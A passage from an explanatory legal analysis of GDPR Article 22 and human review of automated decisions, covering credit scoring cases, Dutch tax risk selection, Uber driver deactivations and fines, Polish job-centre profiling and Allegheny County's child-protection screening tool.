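In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court set out what a scoring company must tell people. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK nothing about its method except that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The ruling was final, but the company provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged this decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which referred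 the case to the Court of Justice.

The expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information the company had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month.

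In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court held that a person is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation is mainly meant to let her express her view and contest the decision, which she can't do properly without knowing the reasons. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must make clear which of her data the company used, and the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much a change in those data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the rating Dun & Bradstreet had sent her was different from the one behind the refusal, the company also had to explain the difference.

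In such an explanation, the agency might tell the loan applicant that she would have scored 640 without the unpaid telephone bill. She would know at once what to dispute, whereas a formula with forty coefficients would probably not help her. However, the agency chooses which changes to describe, so it could mention the telephone bill and leave out that her postcode had lowered her score by just as much. She would be entitled to know that it had used her postcode, but the Court did not require it to describe the effect of every item.

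A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state may not fix the result of that weighing in advance. In the SyRI case, by contrast, the Dutch State refused to show its risk model even to the judges.

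This procedure can expose a false explanation only if the applicant takes her case as far as a judge, and even then she may never see the evidence herself. CK won a final ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later. Few people would persist for so long over a phone contract, which supports Binns's objection that contesting a decision takes resources.

The right also belongs to the applicant, so a loan officer who doubts the 585 can't use it to demand an explanation from the agency. Unless the bank has arranged to receive the reasons for the score, the officer must decide whether to overrule it without knowing them.

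### How strongly is strongly?

The Court of Justice took the words "draws strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question and did not define them. It came closest to a definition when it said that the score played a "determining role" in granting credit and that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a fixed cutoff clearly meets this description, but the judgment offers little guidance on less extreme cases.

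The share of low-scoring applicants a bank refuses shows how often its decisions match the score, but not how strongly it draws on the score. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 such applicants and another refuses 70. The second bank may still draw more strongly on the score. Officers at the first may have read every file and found that 97 applicants could not afford the loan, while those at the second may follow the score blindly except for existing customers, whom the bank always accepts.

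A better test would be whether the outcome changes when the score changes and everything else in the file stays the same. A regulator could give loan officers applications that differ only in the score and compare their decisions. The Court did not require such a test, and its reliance on what happens "in almost all cases" suggests that a very high refusal rate may be enough evidence.

The uncertainty is awkward for credit agencies because the legal status of their scores depends on how other companies use them. The same score of 585 could be a decision when one bank receives it and only information when another does. A cautious agency would treat every score as a decision, but a less cautious one could use its contracts to forbid customers from relying mainly on the score. Banks could then have employees sign off on refusals, which would recreate the incentive for nominal review that the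 ruling ought to reduce.

It is also unclear what happens when a bank combines the agency's score with income and account history in its own model. The score might contribute a tenth of the result or most of it, and the bank may not know which for a particular applicant. This also affects the right to an explanation from the agency, since Dun & Bradstreet's duty to CK followed from the rules on automated decisions. An applicant may therefore need to show how the bank used her score before she can insist on learning how the agency calculated it.

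### Filters that come before the human

Reuben Binns and the legal scholar Michael Veale examined such arrangements before the SCHUFA ruling, in their 2021 article *Is that your final decision?* They call a process "multi-stage profiling" when several steps, some automated and some human, lead to an outcome. One of their concerns is that an organisation may involve humans adequately in general and still leave some people with a fully automated decision.

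A lender's software might, for example, refuse everyone who scores below 500, approve everyone above 700 and send the rest to a loan officer. Of 1,000 applicants, 150 fall below 500 and 400 go to the officer, who reads each file carefully. Nobody considers the 150, who probably include some of the people with the most serious errors in their records, even though the lender can truthfully say that its staff review hundreds of applications and overrule many scores. Human involvement has to be assessed for each applicant, because an average over the whole system would hide this group.

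Binns and Veale also point out that an early automated step can rule out certain outcomes even when a human makes a real choice later. If the software lets the officer choose only between a refusal and a loan at 14% interest, she cannot offer the 6% loan the applicant might have deserved, however carefully she judges the case, and an inspection of her work would find nothing wrong with it.

They doubted that courts and regulators could interpret Article 22 clearly and consistently for many realistic processes of this kind. The SCHUFA ruling partly answers this doubt by allowing an early step to count as a decision itself. This works well for the 150 applicants whom the filter refused outright. The ruling is much harder to apply if the filter only selects whom an official investigates and the official then reaches her own conclusion.

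### The Dutch dispute over tax returns

The Dutch tax authority and benefits service use filters of this second kind. They receive too many returns and applications to check by hand, so software selects the ones staff should examine and settles the rest automatically. The finance ministry asked the state advocate, the law firm that advises the Dutch government, how this practice related to Article 22.

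Pels Rijcken's answer, *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (March 2024), includes ten sample selection criteria. Most concern the content of a return, such as deductions that are high relative to income or a first deduction of mortgage interest. One concerns the taxpayer's history and circumstances: earlier corrections, payment behaviour, fines, a post office box address or many people registered at the same address. If the criteria select more returns than the staff can handle, the tax authority's software narrows them down further, taking account of the backlog and the available staff, so these can affect whether anyone looks at a return.

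Pels Rijcken interpreted "profiling" broadly, to include evaluating income and deductions. This matters because the Dutch exception for public authorities doesn't cover decisions based on profiling. The firm's conclusion appears in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of Dutch public agencies. The firm warned that the courts had not yet settled the open terms of Article 22, but thought that automated risk selection could probably amount to automated decision-making, in which case the government would need a specific law to permit it.

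The ministry also consulted the data protection authority (AP), whose answer of October 2024 was more convenient for the government. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the AP agreed that much of the selection was profiling. It noted that software which marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the other 99%, by classing them as low-risk. It also accepted that selecting a return, or not selecting it, is a "decision" under Article 22. But in its view an ordinary check does not significantly affect a taxpayer. She has to spend time answering questions, and any mistakes are more likely to be found, but anyone who files a return can expect that.

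The AP concluded that authorities may select cases automatically without specific legislation on five conditions:

- they have investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it;
- they check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway;
- the selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention;
- it does not automatically have other significant effects, for instance because the authority shares the result with other bodies;
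- the person can learn of the selection.

If the software does not select a return, it sets the tax without human involvement. The assessment has legal effects, but the AP does not consider it to be based on profiling, because the amount follows from figures supplied by the taxpayer, her employer or her bank. The Dutch exception therefore applies, and general administrative law provides adequate safeguards. If the software does select the return, an official checks whether the suspicion is justified in this case, so the assessment is not solely automated.

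Selection itself can still have significant effects. The AP does not consider a full audit of a self-employed person's books a significant effect, but it might consider full checks year after year to be one. It also objects to an unannounced home visit that results from the software's selection alone.

The AP's 2024 advice requires the official who reviews a case to know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. Otherwise the process still counts as fully automated. This is stricter than the AP's approach in 2020. The employees who reviewed childcare benefit cases would probably not have met this requirement, because they did not know why the model had selected a file.

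### Objections to the authority's advice

The legal scholar F. Çapkurt criticised the advice in 2025. According to Drouen and colleagues' summary, she argues that some of the five conditions are sound data protection safeguards but do not affect whether Article 22 applies. An authority may, for example, check carefully for discrimination and still let software decide. She also objects that the AP asks what the official knows about the profiling, while the Court of Justice looked at how far the profiling influences what the official does. And if an algorithm's selection is the only reason for an investigation, she thinks the selection itself may be an automated decision.

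Her last main objection is constitutional. European human rights law requires a legal basis for interference with private life, and the Dutch constitution requires an act of parliament. She thinks the advice overlooks this. Three other scholars, Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani, find the AP ambivalent about what counts as a decision. They see some merit in both readings but believe case law most supports treating the selection as a prohibited decision if it significantly affects the person. The AP replied that its advice addressed a specific income tax case and was not a commentary on SCHUFA, and that it had taken fundamental rights into account.

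The comparison with SCHUFA supports the AP in one respect, because a low credit score nearly always led to a refusal, whereas a selected tax return leads to an investigation whose result depends on what the official finds. But Çapkurt is right that the software alone determines who is investigated. Whether Article 22 applies then depends on how burdensome the investigation is. The AP's answer is reasonable for a first-time home buyer who has to send in a mortgage statement, but it would be much less reasonable for a parent whose childcare payments stop while she waits for the review.

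Knowledge and influence are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Officials may defer to the software even if they know all its rules, or judge the file independently without knowing any. Some agencies told Drouen and colleagues that they hide the decision tree or score from staff to keep them unbiased, and one adds randomly chosen people to the list so staff can't assume everyone on it is suspect. These are sensible precautions against automation bias, but hiding how the selection works conflicts with the AP's requirement that officials understand it.

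### What the government has done since

The cabinet accepted the AP's advice in December 2024 and told public agencies to put the safeguards into practice. A member of parliament then asked whether the AP was interpreting Article 22 less strictly than the Court of Justice. In its letter of March 2025, the justice ministry said it saw no sign of this, since the AP and the Court both required more than the mere presence of a human. It did not address the narrower objection that a selection can be significant before any human is involved.

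By August 2025, ten months after taking its position, the AP doubted that the tax authority met the conditions on which that position depended. Its letter to the responsible state secretary that month, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), drew on the tax authority's own answers. The authority was using more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, the reasons for the criteria were based on general experience or were missing from the records. The authority did not seem to check systematically for discrimination, and for some tools there was no human intervention or it did not know whether there was any. The AP noted that the law does not always require such intervention, but asked for a plan by 1 December to test all the tools and assess whether specific legislation was necessary after all.

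The problem extends beyond the tax authority. Of 50 public agencies that answered Drouen and colleagues' question about automated risk selection, 22% said they used it and 10% did not know. The response rate was low, so these figures are only indicative. From interviews with staff at eleven agencies, the researchers got the impression that Article 22 did not prohibit the tools described, but they did not examine how those tools worked in practice.

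Many of the agencies believed that selection had no effect on how staff handled a file. One interviewee was more sceptical, saying that human intervention could mean only initialling a document, in which case the computer still decided. Another agency had replaced a fixed list of steps with discretion for its employees so that their involvement would be meaningful.

Drouen and colleagues found that the agencies' decisions did not mention that risk selection had played a part. According to the AP, an authority should in principle tell people why it selected them, no later than when it announces the decision. A taxpayer who believes the software decided her case would first have to find out that it had selected her.

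## Uber: drivers deactivated by software

Uber can block a driver's account temporarily or permanently, which it calls deactivation. The driver finds out immediately because she can no longer accept rides, but it is much harder for her to find out whether a person made the decision. Two sets of proceedings in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, have dealt with deactivation. In the first, drivers accused of fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. In the second, a complaint by French drivers led the Dutch data protection authority (AP) to fine Uber in August 2026.

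### Two opposite rulings in 2021

On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had deactivated a group of drivers by solely automated decisions, and annulled those decisions. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), Uber had given the drivers no further explanation and no chance to appeal. The court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* (2021) records. It gave judgment by default because Uber had not appeared, so it heard nothing from the company about what its staff did.

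Two weeks later, on 11 March, the same court reached the opposite result in a case brought by four drivers. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (Van Helden, 2021), Uber believed that drivers had posed as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or had manipulated the app to spot expensive rides before accepting them.

This time Uber explained its procedure, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG* (Zwenne, 2022). Software checks for signs of fraud. Depending on how serious they are, Uber either warns the driver or has an employee of its Risk team investigate. The employee follows internal protocols but also considers other facts that seem relevant. If the employee finds a consistent pattern of fraud, Uber may deactivate the account permanently, but only if a second employee agrees.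 If the two disagree, a third employee investigates.

The court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, note that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's account. The three scholars considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. But Uber had described what its employees were supposed to do, which is weak evidence of what they did in these four cases. Requiring two employees to agree also adds little if both rely on the same software signal.

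The court also held that Article 22 did not apply to the temporary block that followed a fraud signal. It assumed that Uber imposed the block automatically and lifted it once the driver contacted an employee. Because the block had no lasting effect, the court found that it did not affect drivers significantly.

On the same day, the court took a stricter view of Ola, a competing ride-hailing company whose software docked drivers' pay for rides it classed as invalid. The court found those deductions significant because they affected the drivers' contractual rights, and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. It is odd that the court gave more weight to a deduction from one fare than to the loss of access to all fares. The best explanation is that Ola kept the money, while Uber said that it restored access as soon as the driver got in touch.

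### The reviewers in Kraków

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of them. It found that Uber had based its decisions about them solely on automated processing. The decisions had legal effects, since Uber had ended their contracts, and cost the drivers their income from the platform.

Uber again relied on its two-stage procedure. The software first applied dozens of rules, and then two members of the Risk team decided, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the team worked in Kraków. The court held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

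The court was persuaded mostly by the lack of evidence from Uber. The company had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions about the three drivers. Nothing showed that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

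The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court thought it made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. Uber had also told this driver what conduct had led to the deactivation, whereas its messages to the other three gave no specific details.

An interview is better evidence than a protocol because it shows that an employee dealt with this particular driver and could have heard information the software did not have. But it does not show that the driver's answers could have changed the result, since the employee may only have read out the accusation, noted the denial and confirmed the deactivation. If courts require only that a conversation took place, a company could satisfy them with a short scripted call.

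Uber told the judges that people made the deactivation decisions, but its own privacy notice made this harder to believe. BDK Advokati report that during the period in question the notice listed the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making.

The 2023 judgment also made Uber bear the consequences of missing evidence, since the company lost because its account was not detailed enough. In 2021 the drivers had lost because they had not contested Uber's account. A party to a Dutch civil case normally has to prove the facts it relies on, and Zwenneblog (2023) raises the question of whether a companion ruling of the same day partly reversed that burden. It is reasonable to demand more from the company, because a driver in London cannot know what an employee in Kraków looked at. The GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance also supports this. But Uber's failure to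 substantiate its reviewers' influence does not prove that they had none. The Risk team may have cleared many drivers, who then had no reason to sue.

### What Uber had to disclose

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions and to give the three drivers the personal data behind the deactivations, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a note on this judgment and two companion rulings about Uber and Ola, a company must disclose the factors it took into account and their respective weight at an aggregate level. The information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision.

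Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade its checks. The court replied that these concerns could not justify withholding everything. Metikoš reads the rulings as leaving room for partial disclosure that would still protect the companies' secrets.

Metikoš calls the rulings only a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš prefers the broader reading of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted that right in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. The software may have raised the suspicion in the same way for all four drivers, but under the court's narrower reading, Uber did not have to explain how it did so for the fourth driver, because an employee had interviewed that driver.

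On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the order in the case of two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal. Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, with no upper limit. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the drivers' union that had supported the case, gives the fullest account. Uber had supplied more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. It also argued again that the decisions had not been automated, a claim the Court of Appeal had already rejected. The judge thought it possible that Uber was "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business and revenue model.

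Uber maintained that "very specific circumstances" had caused the software to flag the accounts and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). Even if that was true, it could not help the drivers much, because a driver accused of inventing cancelled trips needs to know which trips looked suspicious, and she cannot learn that from a description of the Risk team's working methods.

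### The French complaint

The second case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The complaint, which the organisation supplemented in 2021, covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated deactivation. The CNIL passed it to the AP, the Dutch authority, because the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads such cases.

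The AP dealt with the subjects one by one. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in July 2024 for the data transfers. The third decision, dated 17 August 2026 and published on 21 August, fined Uber B.V. and its American parent company €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

The AP's findings concern different deactivations from the ones that the Court of Appeal had judged:

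| Type of deactivation | Drivers' cases in Amsterdam | AP decision of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | Automatic, but without significant effect (District Court, March 2021) | Unlawful automated decision |
| Permanent, for suspected fraud | Solely automated for three drivers but not for a fourth (Court of Appeal, 2023) | Not part of the violation |
| Temporary, for low customer ratings | Not at issue | Unlawful automated decision |
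| Permanent, for persistently low ratings | Not at issue | Unlawful automated decision |

Uber's systems might flag a driver for fraud if the driver appeared to have taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or to have accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Toby Sterling, a Reuters journalist who had seen the decision, gives these examples in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Such flags can easily be wrong. A driver may leave the usual route because the police have closed a road, and an employee could quickly find this out by asking her before blocking the account.

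The CNIL's summary refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the decision-making, so the AP did not need to assess the quality of any human review. It still had to find that the effects were significant, which it did because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money through Uber.

The AP's position on temporary blocks contradicts the District Court's view of March 2021. The court had relied on Uber's statement that drivers regained access once they made contact, so it matters how long that took in practice. A driver blocked from Friday evening to Monday can miss her best shifts of the week, while a block that ends after a ten-minute phone call is only a nuisance. The AP's position is compatible with its advice on tax returns because, unlike a blocked driver, a taxpayer whose return is selected by software keeps earning while an official looks at it.

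The AP separately found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* bases this finding on Article 13 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to inform people when they collect their data. The Amsterdam cases concerned a different duty, because those drivers had asked for an explanation after losing their accounts. A driver who knew beforehand that a low average rating could end her work automatically might have challenged unfair ratings while she still had an account. The Board says Uber has stopped both violations.

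### The size of the fine and Uber's defence

The GDPR caps fines for such violations at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AP put Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, so the cap was roughly €1.78 billion. The fine was about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. Only the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 was larger.

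Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because so few drivers were affected. It told Reuters that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year of the period and leaves out everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it is unfair to the AP to divide the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver. GDPR fines are also meant to deter, and a fine based only on the earnings of 126 drivers would hardly deter a company of Uber's size.

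Uber also disputes the facts. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, but the AP found that software had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings. Uber says that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. This does not answer the finding that no person took part in the suspension itself. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a written statement in which Uber said that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that it now offers human reviews and a chance to appeal. Ending a practice may persuade a regulator to set a lower fine, but it does not make the earlier decisions lawful.

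Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final court decision. The company is also still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024. Sterling notes that appeals often reduce or overturn large fines on technology companies, so the amount may well change. PPC Land suggests that the legal analysis would have been different if the European Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 had already been law.

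The drivers receive nothing from the fine. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which had helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Proving that nobody looked, and proving that looking mattered

In the French drivers' case, the AP found that no reviewer was involved. In the Amsterdam case, Uber had reviewers but could not show that they influenced the result. Article 22 treats the two situations alike, but proving each one requires different evidence.

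A company's own records should usually show whether anyone reviewed a decision. If the system blocked an account two seconds after a rating fell below the limit, and no employee had opened the file, nobody reviewed the decision. A regulator can demand those records, but a driver has to ask for them and may wait years, as the two drivers in the penalty case did. Uber can rebut the finding that nobody reviewed its decisions by producing, for example, a log showing that an employee examined each low-rated driver's file before the permanent deactivation.

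Such a log would show that the AP was wrong to find a complete absence of human intervention, but Uber would not necessarily win the case. The dispute would then be about whether the employee had any real influence, the point on which Uber lost in 2023. Records of who clicked a button and when are of little use on that point. Uber would need to show what information the employee had, whether she was allowed to clear the driver, and how often employees cleared drivers.

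Figures on cleared drivers need careful reading because a high rate of agreement with the software, like a bank's high refusal rate, does not show whether the team followed it blindly. Cases in which the software was wrong, such as the detour around a closed road, are more informative. A team that regularly found such explanations and restored the accounts clearly had influence, even if the total was small. The Court of Appeal asked for much less, and one or two examples of drivers whom the team had cleared after talking to them might have been enough.

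The Court of Appeal ruled eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. If the reasoning in SCHUFA also applies within a single company, a driver could argue that the fraud signal was itself the decision because the Risk team nearly always followed it. She would not have to show that the team's employees were careless, but she would still need figures, which Uber holds, on how often they disagreed with the software.

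## Reviewers at work: job seekers in Poland and child protection in Allegheny County

Uber could not show the Amsterdam judges what its reviewers in Kraków had changed. Much more is known about what reviewers did in two public services, because researchers obtained official records and interviewed staff. Polish job centres used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its staff a risk score for most reported families. Staff in both services could overrule the software, but the Polish counsellors seldom did. The Allegheny screeners overruled it often, and more often when the score was wrong.

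Both sets of evidence are now historical. Poland abandoned its system in 2019, and the main American studies cover decisions made before 2020.

### The Polish questionnaire

The Polish labour ministry introduced profiling in 2014, when job centres had far more clients than they could help. In 2011, fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people received training, a subsidised job or similar support. About 90% of the registered unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority, so counsellors had to choose among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, explain that the job centres belonged to local government, so the ministry could not give them orders. It used profiling to regain some control over who got help.

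A counsellor interviewed each client using a questionnaire of 24 questions. The software answered eight of them from existing records, such as the client's age, sex, education and length of unemployment. The counsellor asked the other 16 and ticked answers from a fixed list. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant that the person seemed harder to employ. The points counted towards either "distance from the labour market" or "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". The software added them up, multiplied the sums by coefficients, compared the result with fixed cutoffs and proposed a profile:

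- Profile I was for the most employable people, who got help finding vacancies and other services only if the job centre could justify them.
- Profile II gave access to the widest range of support, including training and subsidised jobs, but people who did not cooperate could lose all their entitlements.
- Profile III excluded people from the regular programmes. They could join special programmes or services run by contractors, but job centres seldom offered any.

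The ministry adjusted the formula on pilot data until about 20% of people fell into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. It later changed the target to 15–70–15, which it expected to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, although their circumstances had not changed. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the actual proportions as 2%, 65% and 33%.

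The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers because it expected people to lie to get better support. Clients therefore had to guess which answers counted. For one question, counsellors asked clients what they were ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. The listed answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, and working without a contract. In its handbook, the ministry treated all of these as signs of a good attitude, although Polish law requires a written employment contract.

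### Fewer than one change in a hundred

The counsellor made the final choice of profile and could reject the software's proposal. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) traces the often-quoted share of changed profiles, 0.58% of all profilings, to a letter that the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015. The figure is therefore sound for the system's early period. Sztandar-Sztanderska's later article with Mazur puts the share below 4%, which is still very low. By the time of the letter, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to use this power but hardly ever did.

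Counsellors could accept the proposed profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. A message highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded every change. They also had little time, with an average of 234 clients each in 2014. At one understaffed office, an interview took about seven minutes and staff processed 60 to 70 people a day. Nationally, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most lasted four minutes or less in 2015.

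In a later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors were reluctant to overrule the software even though they were critical of it. The article attributes this reluctance to policy and workplace conditions, including electronic surveillance, management and workload. The reluctance does not look like automation bias, since the counsellors doubted the software. The article also finds that individuals differed in how far they took responsibility for the decision. *How Context Matters*, a further study of the same system, adds the technology and the staff's professionalism to these factors.

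Some counsellors also influenced the profile without formally changing it. The 22 possible answers to the question about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client whose only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score.

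The 0.58% leaves out all of this, so it understates how much counsellors influenced the results. But the hidden adjustments were not effective review, because they left no written reason as a formal change did. Clients could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and they could not appeal against the profile.

Counsellors did not always have a motive to correct a profile either. The government paid job centres bonuses for placing people in work, which encouraged staff to concentrate on promising clients. Some offices saw people in profile III only twice a year. One counsellor considered this an advantage because "I don't have to take care of them."

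The Polish system ended before the SCHUFA ruling, but under the ruling's reasoning its calculation could be regarded as the real decision, since counsellors accepted more than 99% of the proposals. The cases differ, however, because a Polish counsellor supplied two-thirds of the answers, while nobody at SCHUFA took part in calculating a score. The counsellor had a great deal of influence before the calculation but used very little afterwards, when the law expects a reviewer to exercise it.

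### The constitutional ruling

In October 2015, Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, published a report on profiling based on statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Panoptykon called for a right to appeal against the profile. The ministry had refused to disclose the formula, but in 2016 an administrative court ruled that it was public information, and Panoptykon obtained it.

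Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled them unconstitutional in 2018 (case K 53/16). The minister had listed the types of data in a regulation, whereas the constitution required parliament to specify them in a statute. Parliament could have repaired this procedural defect by moving the list into the statute, but that would not have given job seekers an appeal or counsellors more time.

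The government withdrew the system in 2019 instead. According to AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*, an official evaluation found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

### The Allegheny score

Allegheny County has 1.2 million inhabitants and includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of the more serious allegations of abuse. For other reports, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016.

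The first version had two models. One estimated the risk that somebody would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. The other estimated the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened the report in. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score for the family. If one child scored 15 for foster care and every other score was 10 or below, the screen would show 15.

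A foster care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, but a supervisor could still screen out the report after documenting the reasons. Staff were free to disagree with lower scores.

Caseworkers gathered information and made their own recommendation before they ran the tool and passed the file to a supervisor for the final decision. They could also consult the county records that the software used to calculate the score, including a family's earlier contact with child protection, arrests, and treatment for mental health or addiction.

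### A natural test with wrong scores

For more than a year, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score because some database queries returned zeros. The software could then miss, for example, part of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether staff followed the wrong scores, an experiment nobody could ethically have arranged with real children.

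The three researchers recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores that were displayed. They used records from January 2015 to December 2017, and left out reports that the law required staff to investigate, that concerned families already under investigation, or that had no score. This left 11,802 reports, involving 27,575 records of individual children.

The tool changed which reports staff screened in, though the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

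Yet the staff did not follow the tool blindly. They screened in 66% of all reports that it flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. The pattern was clearer when the displayed score was too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Of the families investigators visited in this range, they later opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators did not see the score, so their decisions support the staff's judgment.

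De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against faulty scores. The evidence supports this, but staff were better at noticing a child in danger than at sparing a family an unnecessary investigation. They still sent investigators to more than half of the families whom the tool had flagged by mistake, and below the highest range of scores they showed no clear tendency to correct those that were too high.

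The study also defines an error as a difference between the displayed score and the recalculated one, so it cannot identify cases in which the model worked as intended but was wrong about the family. Staff may not have realised that any particular score was faulty. If a caller described a serious situation, staff would have tended to screen in the report regardless of the score. This is useful protection against bad data, but it does not require the ability to detect a malfunction.

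### Racial disparities with and without staff

About 13.5% of the county's population is Black, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked whether staff widened or narrowed the disparity between Black and white children that the tool alone would have produced. They compared actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The data contained 51,750 entries, one for each child in each report. In July 2021 the researchers also observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors.

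In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as a single identification number that could refer to several children, and supplied a corrected set. In an *Extended Analysis* of the study, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations on 35,697 entries. The table gives the corrected shares of children screened in, with the original gap for comparison.

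| Who decided | Black children | White children | Corrected gap | Original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |

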